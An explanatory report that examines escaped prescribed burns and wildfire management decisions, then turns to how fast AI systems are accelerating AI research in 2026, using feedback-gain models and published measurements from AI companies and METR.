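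The fire crossing the road was the clearest of these, because a confinement strategy depends on its barriers and the managers had chosen the road as one. But the area covered by the strategy document did not fully include the buildings on the rim, so a manager could have renewed the strategy without having to consider what would happen if the fire reached them.

At 3:30 pm on 11 July the wind shifted and drove the fire over its lines, and it burned 11 homes and several office buildings. The following night, in gusts of up to 40 miles an hour, it grew by 500 acres and destroyed the lodge (HSToday, *National Park Update on Dragon Bravo Fire*). Managers approved fire retardant only after that (Bryan (2026), *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge*). A team for complex fires took over on 14 July. The fire destroyed 114 buildings and outbuildings (KNAU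 (2026)) and burned about 145,500 acres before crews fully contained it in late September. Fighting it cost $141 million.

The park blamed a sudden wind far stronger than the forecast. The Interior reviewers concluded that the most important causes "were not environmental" and that many of the problems had been foreseeable. The wind may well have been a surprise, but the road was behind the fire whatever the forecast was. The reviewers' emphasis does suit the department, whose deputy secretary ordered the review and whose new fire service responded to it by calling for a "unified and aggressive approach" to wildfires. The evidence is much stronger on whether the park should have renewed the strategy on 11 July than on whether it should have let any of the fire burn. On the question of letting it burn at all, the National Park Service's *Dragon Bravo Fire BAER Executive Summary*, an assessment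 of the damage to the land, classed 68% of the burned park land as low severity and only 1% as high, so most of the forest had roughly the kind of fire that managers hope for.

The park also gave conflicting accounts of its strategy. Its early social media posts described "confine and contain" as allowing fire its natural role. After the lodge had burned, it told the Associated Press, in a statement that the Las Vegas Review-Journal carried, that the fire had been under "full suppression" from the outset. A month later, the superintendent's slides (Keable, 2025, *Grand Canyon National Park Updates*) gave the strategy as confine and contain. Part of the confusion came from the terms. Interior's list of suppression strategies includes confine and contain and, as a separate option, letting a fire burn for its ecological benefits. The reviewers found that staff disagreed about what the words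 meant. Managers who disagree about whether the purpose is to stop the fire or to let it do some good will probably also disagree about when the strategy has failed.

### Who decides when nobody lights anything

If the people planning a prescribed burn are busy, unsure or unable to agree, they don't light it. But a lightning fire keeps burning while managers decide what to do, so a manager who does nothing has in effect chosen to let it burn.

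At Dragon Bravo that choice formally belonged to one person, who was also running a national park. The reviewers found that leaders' roles did not match their expertise or their authority to decide, and that the necessary delegations of authority were missing. No one had a role equivalent to that of a burn boss, who can refuse to go ahead.

Managers can examine a decision to let a fire run by asking whether they would have lit it there that day. On the North Rim in early July 2025, they almost certainly wouldn't have, because the region was in a persistent drought and dense fuel stood close to historic buildings. That doesn't prove they had to put the fire out. Declining to light a fire avoids the risk altogether, but fighting a lightning fire puts crews in danger, takes them away from other fires and may fail anyway. Managers can reasonably let a fire run that nobody would have lit, but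 they need a reason specific to that fire, such as the danger to crews, and can't rely on the general benefits of fire in forests.

The distinction also becomes less clear during any prescribed burn. Once the crew stops lighting, the checklist and the authorisation have served their purpose, and the crew is managing an existing fire. From Thursday evening at Lower North Fork, and from the end of January at Calf Canyon, the default was the same as at Dragon Bravo: the fire would continue unless somebody chose to go back and put it out.

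The Interior reviewers recommended that fire leaders regularly re-evaluate their strategy based on the weather, the fire's behaviour and the crews available. Regular reviews alone would not have been enough, since the superintendent had already renewed the strategy twice in five days. It would help more if the strategy lapsed automatically when the fire crossed a named road, or when a red flag warning came out while there was still heat in the unit. The manager would then have to give written reasons for continuing with the same number of people. Such a rule would have applied at Dragon Bravo once the fire crossed its control line, and at Lower North Fork from 12:15 pm on the Sunday, about 25 hours before the fire escaped.

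## How often burns escape, and what agencies changed afterwards

Nearly all prescribed burns end without an escape. GAO's *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024) counted 43 escapes in about 50,000 Forest Service burns from 2012 to 2021, or 0.09%. The Forest Service's own figure is almost twice as high. Its parent department, USDA (2022), reported in the review after the New Mexico fires that the agency lights about 4,500 burns a year and that 99.84% go according to plan, which leaves 0.16%, or about seven escapes a year.

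### Two escape rates

The two sources differ mainly in the number of escapes. Their burn counts are similar, since 4,500 a year for ten years makes 45,000, which is close to GAO's total. GAO's list averages 4.3 escapes a year. Only 2018 and 2021 had seven or more, and no five years in a row averaged more than 5.4, so USDA's figure of seven must cover other years or include events that GAO left out. USDA didn't state the period, and GAO quoted both figures without reconciling them. GAO's rate is better documented because GAO names each fire.

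Neither rate measures exactly how often crews lose control. Both leave out spot fires that crews caught in time. A burn can also be declared a wildfire without crossing its boundary. GAO described one that stayed inside its boundary but smouldered for weeks and threatened a nearby community with smoke. Officials declared it a wildfire largely because that let them order and pay for aircraft.

Other agencies seem to have similar escape rates. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center knew of 14 escapes among 16,626 burns across the country in 2012, or 0.08%. Its library had reviews of only half of these escapes. The center learned of the rest from agency notices and the press, so it may have missed others.

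### Why a low rate does not settle the expected harm

The expected harm of a burn is the chance that it escapes multiplied by the average harm of an escape. That average is hard to estimate because it depends mostly on a few large fires. The median escape on GAO's list burned 68 acres outside the planned area, but the mean was about 2,100. Five of the escapes account for three-quarters of all the acres burned outside the planned areas.

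The table below combines GAO's ten years of data with the 2022 New Mexico fire, which formed when two escaped burns merged. For simplicity, it leaves out the other burns of 2022.

| | 2012–2021 | With the New Mexico fire |
|---|---|---|
| Burns | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Escapes | 43 | 45 |
| Escape rate | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Acres burned outside planned areas | 89,600 | about 430,000 |
| Acres per burn lit | 1.8 | 8.6 |

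The escape rate stays the same, but the expected damage per burn, measured in acres, rises almost fivefold. One fire burned as many acres as 5,000 escapes of median size.

At the end of 2021, the largest escape in the record for the previous ten years had burned 20,881 acres. A fire 16 times as large started about three months later. The record also excludes Cerro Grande and Lower North Fork, which other agencies lit.

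The record is too short to show how often to expect another fire like the one in New Mexico. One every ten years would add about 7.6 acres to the expected damage of each burn, while one every fifty years would add about 1.5. Acres are also a crude measure, because a small fire in a town can do more harm than a large one in a remote forest. Six of the 43 escapes damaged structures.

### What the escapes have in common

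Most research on the causes of escapes relies on the reviews agencies write afterwards. Two GAO analysts read the documents for all 43 escapes and agreed on the factors behind each one, and GAO also interviewed people about four of them. USDA's team used more than 20 years of reviews and its members' own experience. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center compared the seven 2012 escapes for which it had reviews, six of them from the Forest Service. Schwope, Kubiak and colleagues examined 14 escapes on Fish and Wildlife Service land in *National Review Escaped Prescribed Fires* (2006), after the agency noticed an unusual number in 2005 and 2006.

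These studies repeatedly found plans that misjudged the fuel. GAO listed wrong vegetation types, failure to account for drought, and underestimates of complexity. In 2012, six of the seven reviews discussed how well the staff knew the fuel or the unit. USDA also found test fires in unrepresentative places and burning at the hot, dry end of the prescription. It noted that crews who start early to avoid the upper limits tend to reach them sooner than expected.

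Getting reinforcements was another common problem. Five of the seven reviews from 2012 raised questions about paying for contingency resources, twelve years after a mistaken belief about funding had affected decisions at Cerro Grande. In one of GAO's cases, the plan said extra crews would arrive within an hour, but some came the next day. The plan also named one resource that the Forest Service had no agreement to use on prescribed burns.

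Many escapes happened well after ignition. The seven burns of 2012 escaped an average of about a week after crews lit them, and only two escaped on the first day. Six of the 14 Fish and Wildlife Service escapes came from fires in ground fuels, which are less affected by wind and humidity than surface fires are. Schwope and colleagues therefore wanted separate limits for the patrol period, such as continuing to patrol for 48 hours after the last smoke whenever the Keetch-Byram drought index is above 550. They also pointed out that droughts may be years apart, so a burn boss can run many successful burns without ever working in a drought.

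Several of the studies also describe pressure to burn. A district ranger at North Schell, a Nevada burn that escaped in 2012, told reviewers, "If we're in prescription, we're burning." In one of GAO's cases, managers rearranged the ignition to use aircraft and cover more ground. Staff raised concerns but felt they had to go ahead to meet the goals for reducing wildfire risk.

These studies are good evidence of what can go wrong, but poor evidence of how much each factor raises the risk, because none of them compared escapes with burns that went well. Drought was present in 18 of GAO's 43 cases, or 42%. What that implies depends on how many of the other 50,000 burns also took place in drought, which GAO did not report:

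| Share of all burns in drought (invented) | Risk of escape in drought, compared with other burns |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 3 times as high |
| 42% | the same |
| 60% | about half as high |

The first row is much more plausible than the last because drought dries fuel, but that judgement comes from the physics of fire, not from the count.

Of the 43 escapes, two came from burns rated high complexity, 29 from burns rated moderate and 12 from burns rated low. This doesn't necessarily mean that high-rated burns are less likely to escape. They may be rare or get better crews, or planners may rate dangerous burns too low. All 12 low-rated escapes were pile burns, and together they burned less than 1,200 acres outside their planned areas, so pile burns looked like a minor risk until one caused the Calf Canyon fire.

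Hindsight is also a problem. Reviewers who know that a burn escaped will look for mistakes and usually find some, but the same mistakes may be common on burns that nobody reviews. The 2005 study *Prescribed Fire Lessons Learned* reduced this problem a little by including near misses among its thirty cases, since a near miss also shows what stopped the fire. A better test would have reviewers assess a random sample of burns, both escaped and contained, without knowing the outcomes.

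### High-reliability organising

Some researchers have started instead from organisations that do dangerous work every day with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study management, attributed this record to five principles. The USDA Forest Service's *Managing the Unexpected in Prescribed Fire and Fire Use Operations* (2004) came out of a workshop on whether fire agencies should adopt them. This report adds the examples from fires.

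- Preoccupation with failure means treating a small failure as a possible sign of a larger weakness. At Las Dispensas, the crew might have asked why trees caught fire during a test that they called successful.
- Reluctance to simplify means looking for details that don't fit the usual description, such as a band of heavy debris in a forest that is mostly light fuel.
- Sensitivity to operations means that leaders know what is happening on the ground at the moment, including who is exhausted.
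- Commitment to resilience means expecting some errors and keeping the means to recover from them, such as a rested relief crew.
- Deference to expertise means that the person who knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

In *Learning from escaped prescribed fires*, Dether and Black (2006) applied this approach to escapes. They were also concerned that agencies often suspend burning after an escape and then cannot meet their goals for reducing fuel.

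The principles fit the known escapes well, but this is weak support because an investigator can nearly always find a small warning that somebody ignored. They also come from studying successes, which has the same flaw as studying only failures. Burn bosses also get far less feedback than an aircraft carrier's crew, which practises the same operations many times a day. At GAO's rate, a burn boss who ran ten average burns a year would expect fewer than one escape per century. Burn bosses can therefore learn very little from a long run of successes about whether their methods are safe.

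The Forest Service had not fully adopted the principles by 2022. USDA's reviewers found that the agency depended on "a single point of success or failure: the burn boss". They wanted staff to communicate and record small problems better, and warned that a can-do attitude could hide early signs of trouble.

### The 2022 pause and the conditions for resuming

Moore suspended all Forest Service burning on 20 May 2022 for a planned 90 days. The review came out in September, and he allowed burning to resume on seven conditions. The table shows the agency's progress on those conditions by March 2024, according to GAO.

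| Condition | Progress by March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Check every burn plan and complexity rating against current conditions before using it | In force, with a new checklist; headquarters left the tracking to the regions |
| Standardise the briefing before an ignition authorisation | In force; it now includes the staff who would send reinforcements |
| Authorise ignition for only 24 hours at a time | In force; one region was preparing a proposal to relax it for pile burns |
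| Have the burn boss confirm on site that the authorisation is still valid, and assess the crew's fatigue, experience and pressures | In force; the new checklist also requires contingency resources within 30 minutes for moderate and high-complexity burns |
| Have the agency administrator present for all high-complexity burns, and a senior manager for 30–40% of moderate ones | In force; being anywhere in the national forest is enough |
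| Discuss the review with all burn staff | Done in all 112 units by January 2023 |
| Appoint a national official to oversee the changes | Done in October 2022, but the role later went to a branch chief with other duties |

Some of these rules might have stopped the Las Dispensas burn. Its reinforcements were too far away to meet the 30-minute limit, and an administrator who had to authorise ignition within a day of the burn would have had more reason to check the humidity forecast.

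The conditions do much less to prevent fires like Calf Canyon. USDA's reviewers recognised that climate change now makes piles burn for longer, but most of the seven conditions cover steps taken before ignition. Burn bosses must now report to administrators on mop-up and monitoring, but no condition sets a standard for deciding that a pile is out.

The new rules also require more qualified managers than the agency has. Staff in all four national forests GAO studied said there were too few to authorise burns daily or be present for them. Three of the four regions set up a virtual desk to find managers elsewhere. Another region got permission to try response times of 60 or 90 minutes for low-risk burns. That may be sensible where the risk really is low, but the exemption depends on a judgement of risk that planners often get wrong.

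Moore also promised five longer-term changes, with mixed results:

- The agency published a national strategy for moving crews and equipment to burns in June 2023.
- It tried out special teams in three areas as part of its work towards dedicated crews.
- It did not write the promised training curriculum for the West, because it and its partners decided that the existing one was good enough. It planned training at five new locations instead.
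- It mapped roads, ridges and other features that could help to contain fires in about 70 of the most fire-prone forests.
- It drafted a standard template for reviewing escapes, which one region was still testing in March 2024. Schwope and colleagues had recommended one to the Fish and Wildlife Service in 2006.

The review suggested more than 40 further actions, and by March 2024 the Forest Service had not decided how many to carry out. It had disbanded the advisory team for the reforms and had set no date for making the seven conditions permanent. GAO recommended that the agency measure how much its work reduces wildfire risk, plan its workforce, write a timetable for the reforms and assess how many people it needs to manage them. In June 2026 GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, though the agency may have made some progress on them.

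### Do reviews change what people do?

In *Learning from escaped prescribed fire reviews* (2011), Black, Thomas and colleagues counted people as having learned from an escape only if they behaved differently on the ground afterwards. To find out whether reviews achieve this, the researchers held five two-day workshops in 2011 with 67 people, most of them from federal fire agencies. About 80% of the participants had taken part in a review, as members of a burn team or as reviewers.

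*Using Escaped Prescribed Fire Reviews to Improve Organizational Learning* (Black, Saveland and colleagues, 2012) found that individuals and burn teams learned a lot, but mostly during the escape or just after it, before the formal review began. Reviewers learned too, and some immediately changed how they wrote their own burn plans. But the researchers heard little evidence of learning across whole agencies, except for changes in national policy after rare, high-profile fires such as Cerro Grande.

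Many of the participants didn't know that reports existed, even for burns they had worked on, and most said they had no time to read them. They saw little sign that anyone checked whether units had carried out the recommendations. Younger firefighters in particular distrusted managers' motives, and people who feared a witch-hunt kept quiet. A review could therefore satisfy headquarters even though its account of what happened was incomplete.

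Crews and senior managers also wanted different things from a review. Crews learned best from exercises that put them in the burn team's position, while managers wanted to know which policies to change. Some participants proposed a separate review for each group. Black and colleagues preferred a shared process that served both, but thought separate reviews might be an improvement if that proved impossible.

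This evidence is limited because participants came forward in response to an invitation, and the researchers recorded what they said about learning without measuring whether their burns became safer. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center was more positive about the 2012 reviews and praised all seven for including lessons, but written lessons don't show that anyone changed their behaviour.

Later evidence mostly supports the pessimistic view. *Organizational learning from prescribed fire escapes* (Black, Hayes and Strickland, 2020) reviewed a decade of efforts to learn from escapes in the United States and Australia and concluded that burns still escaped, "often for the same reasons they always have". GAO noted that national reviews of the Forest Service's programme in 2003 and 2007 had found staffing and training problems similar to those found in 2022.

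The escape counts can't show whether agencies got better at preventing escapes. GAO's list has 16 escapes from 2012 to 2016 and 27 from 2017 to 2021. If the agency lit the same number of burns in each period and the risk of escape stayed constant, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in eight. Agencies may also have improved while drier forests and more nearby houses made burning harder, so the improvement only kept the escape rate from rising further.

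### The case for burning more

The Forest Service's January 2022 strategy called for burning and thinning up to 20 million additional acres of national forest over ten years. Outsiders had long been asking for more fire. Black, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing High Reliability Practices in the Wildland Fire Community*, described a 2006 inspector general's audit as part of a "growing chorus" of these requests.

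According to USDA, prescribed burns reduce the intensity of later wildfires and make them easier and safer to fight. An escaped burn described by GAO supports this. The pile burn, evidently the 2019 Caples burn in California, spread over 3,158 acres outside its planned area. When a large wildfire reached the burned ground a few years later, it slowed and changed direction, which officials said had protected a nearby community. This is a single case, described by people who had worked on the burn.

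The Forest Service also told GAO that two years of work under the strategy had reduced the potential effects of severe fire on homes, water sources and other infrastructure by about 8 to 11%. The agency's estimate covers thinning as well as burning. GAO mainly criticized the agency for still setting targets in acres treated, which rewards treating land that is easy to treat over land where treatment is useful, and can push staff to burn in poor conditions.

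At 1.3 million acres a year, the Forest Service burned about 13 million acres in the ten years GAO reviewed. Escapes burned another 89,600, or about 7 acres for every 1,000 burned on purpose. Adding the New Mexico fire raises that to 33. By this rough calculation, if all wildfire acres were equally harmful and the programme had no other downsides, it would be worthwhile as long as each 1,000 acres of burning prevented more than 33 acres of wildfire.

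That seems achievable but isn't guaranteed. A burn helps only if a wildfire arrives before the fuel grows back, and GAO estimated that regrowth takes about five years in south-eastern pine forests and ten or more in dry western ones. Some acres also do more harm than others when they burn, and the people who lose their homes in an escape may not be the people the burning protects. The calculation uses averages, so it supports a large burning programme but not any particular burn in a drought with houses downwind.

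Climate change strengthens the case for burning but makes each burn more difficult. USDA's reviewers expected hotter and longer droughts to dry out fuels, increase fire activity at night and raise the potential for escapes. The weather will also change when and how often crews can burn. Where suitable days become rarer, a cancelled burn is harder to reschedule, so staff have more reason to use every good day but are also more tempted to burn on doubtful ones.

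Safeguards need not greatly reduce the area burned. In the fiscal year after the pause, with the new conditions in force and extra money from Congress, the Forest Service burned 1.95 million acres, about 50% more than usual. One national forest told GAO that it had replaced acreage targets with the goal of never missing a burn window, and that it now burned more efficiently than many of its neighbours. This approach requires crews to be ready when the weather is right, but staff told GAO that the Forest Service still often schedules compulsory firefighting training in the spring, when crews are needed for burns.

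## Automated AI research in 2026 and the strength of its feedback

Fire agencies can check the case for burning against a record of about 50,000 burns. AI companies have no comparable record for handing AI research to AI systems, because most of the handover has happened since 2025. The companies can measure how much of the work AI systems do and how quickly new systems improve. How far the process could go depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next, which is harder to measure.

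### How the loop works

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train an AI model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The company then adds a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and work for hours as an agent. Researchers look for improvements to every stage, and AI systems now do much of that work:

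1. Researchers pick a goal, such as making pretraining cheaper.
2. AI agents write the code, run experiments on small models, fix what breaks and suggest what to try next.
3. Researchers judge the results and put the best changes into a large training run.
4. The run produces a better model, which does more of the work in the next round.

OpenAI noted in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. People still dominate the first step, high-level planning. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output from January to August 2026 by type of research work, very little of it was planning of this kind.

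### Feedback gain

Suppose one round of research improves the AI systems by an amount x. The better systems then bring about a further improvement of g times x, where g is the feedback gain. That leads to another improvement of g² times x, and so on. The total is

S = x + gx + g²x + g³x + …

Multiplying the series by g gives gS = gx + g²x + g³x + …, which is the original series without its first term. Subtracting this from S leaves S − gS = x, so S = x/(1 − g). The formula holds only when g is below 1, so that the terms shrink towards zero. If g is 1, each round adds another x for as long as the loop runs. If g is above 1, each round adds more than the one before, and there is no finite total.

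The table gives the running total for an initial improvement of 1.

| Rounds completed | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 57.3 |
| Final total | 2 | 10 | none |

With a gain of 0.5, the feedback doubles the original improvement and is nearly finished after four rounds. After two rounds, gains of 0.9 and 1.1 give totals of 1.9 and 2.1 times the original improvement, which are too close to distinguish with a noisy measurement. Small errors in the estimated gain matter most near 1, because the final total is 10 times the original improvement for a gain of 0.9, 20 times for 0.95 and 100 times for 0.99.

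A finite total can still be very large. If x is one doubling in how efficiently AI systems use computing power, a gain of 0.9 leads to ten doublings in total, or roughly a thousandfold increase.

The gain can change from round to round. A fire's gain rises as the grass dries and falls when the fuel runs out. In AI research, the gain could rise as better systems take over more of the work and fall as good ideas become harder to find.

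### Generation time

The series counts rounds, so it does not show how many months the process takes. A loop with a gain of 0.9 and a generation time of one month would multiply the original improvement by about 9 in two years. A loop with a gain of 1.1 and a generation time of one year would only double it in that time, but would eventually overtake the first loop.

Economists' models usually treat improvement as continuous, and some produce a singularity, in which AI capability goes to infinity by a particular date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that anyone in the field literally expects this, but such a model might still describe part of a very fast rise.

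He proved that a loop with separate rounds can reach a singularity only if the improvements add up without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the second condition because they add up to 2, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. A singularity is therefore impossible if the generation time has any minimum above zero, however large each improvement is.

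One of his examples comes from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, the first five would take just under four years, and after that the speed would double once a month, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

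Ord thought a minimum generation time was very likely. A new scaffold can take seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machinery could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expected them to run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He found it plausible that progress would speed up while AI systems shortened the generation time, then settle at a much higher steady rate, and finally level off. This could still be dangerous, because research at ten times its old speed would produce a decade of progress every year.

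### Compute, experiments and harder ideas

When one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit how much faster the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If agents did 90% of research instantly, the remaining 10% would still limit the overall speed-up to ten times. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had already met this problem when agents produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck.

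Experiments also need compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. A researcher who comes up with ideas ten times as fast cannot test them ten times as fast on the same chips, and a long training run takes weeks or months no matter who designed it. OpenAI expected that compute might limit progress more as other bottlenecks eased.

Finding further improvements may also get harder. Ord's starting point was a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, adding researchers helps less than proportionally because they duplicate one another's work, and progress slows as people use up the easy ideas. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency A is like doubling the number of researchers. The model then becomes

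rate of increase of A = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

where k is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. Counted in doublings, the ratio λ/β acts as the feedback gain, because one doubling of the researchers eventually brings λ/β further doublings of efficiency. With λ at 0.6, for instance, the gain is 0.75 if β is 0.8 but 1.2 if β is 0.5. The equation leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it probably makes a gain above 1 look easier to reach than it is.

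These limits mean that a company has to speed up its researchers' work by much more than it wants to speed up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster they would have to work to double the pace:

- Capability depends on both better methods and more compute for training. If only the methods speed up, they must improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
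- Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of this, or about 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace might take about 10 times.

Cotra called her result very uncertain, and other estimates differ. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that working about 5 times as fast would double progress, and interpreted a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project as requiring about 8 times. Anthropic had put the requirement at roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing, which Redwood took to mean about 40 times. So if researchers report that AI makes them five times as fast, progress may have doubled or barely changed.

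### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI aims to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day by November.

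These figures show that researchers find agents worth using, but they measure effort, and an agent can spend a workday on something that proves useless. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its compute had grown a lot over the same period.

In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

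A success rate is a better measure of progress than hours of use, but it depends on which tasks researchers hand over. The rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn what agents are good at, and it can understate progress if they start to hand over harder tasks. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. It found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

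### What Anthropic has measured

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI systems. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February.

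The Chinese technology site IT之家 described how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated the AI's part in it on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. No category reached full autonomy.

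An AI model was therefore rating its own product line, and its ratings may be too high or too low in ways nobody has measured. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in the work. More than 90% of the work was rated at or above "collaboration", the level just below "led". If much of it was close to the threshold between the two levels in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work up to "led" in six months.

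Favaro and Clark also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines and not their value. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark believed the true figure was somewhat lower, and pointed out that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

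They also reported two tests of whether Claude can do the parts of research that involve judgement. In one, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% of it after working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

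The other test used 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement seems to be improving, but these results don't show that it is better than the researchers'.

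### An outside estimate of the pace

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, analysing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarised the results. On an index that combines many test scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

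The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so the pace on messier work could be different.

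Readers cannot check the most important part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to publish its main conclusions about risk, which makes its estimate more credible than a company's own would be.

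An acceleration of this size can happen without feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a similar index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Claude was then writing almost none of Anthropic's code, so people must have produced that acceleration largely by themselves. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the newer acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to it in late 2025.

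### Why none of these figures is the feedback gain

To estimate the feedback gain, a company would have to know how much its last improvement contributed to the next one. That means comparing its progress with what it would have achieved using the older model. All the published figures can rise without any change in the gain.

| Measure | What could raise it without raising the gain |
|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Agents doing more work of little value |
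| Code per engineer | Longer programs, or clean-up that people used to skip |
| Share of research led by AI | Many tasks crossing the line between two levels |
| Success rate on tasks | Researchers handing over tasks that suit agents |
| Pace of improvement in test scores | A new method that people invented |

The gain can also be high when these figures are low. An AI system that did 2% of the research but found a much better way to train its successor would contribute more than one that wrote all the code for experiments that failed.

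METR's estimate of the pace comes closest to measuring the gain, but it fits several values. If people contribute the same improvement in every round and feedback from earlier rounds adds to it, the earlier table gives the pace in each round. A pace of 1.9 matches a gain of 0.9 in the second round or 0.5 in the fourth. A gain of 1.1 gives a pace of 2.1 in the second round, which is well inside METR's confidence interval. The estimate could therefore reflect feedback that has almost stopped raising the pace or feedback that will keep raising it.

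Later measurements would separate these cases, because with a gain of 0.5 the pace would never exceed twice the original. But an analyst would need to know the generation time to work out how many rounds had passed. Ord suggested that governments might require leading companies to report it. A company could also have some research teams, chosen at random, keep using an older model for a few months, and compare how much each group's work improved the next model. That would slow some of its researchers, so a company in a race has a strong reason not to try it.

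Ord warned more generally that researchers could not tell from growth measurements whether progress was heading for a singularity, even if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, because that depends on how the loop behaves later.

### How fast it could go

METR's estimate was higher than many people had expected. Anthropic itself did not yet believe in August that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed that judgement later, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential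 RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, argued that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. In her view, this was much earlier than most outside researchers had projected, including the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes very rapid progress. Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that the research could still run into bottlenecks.

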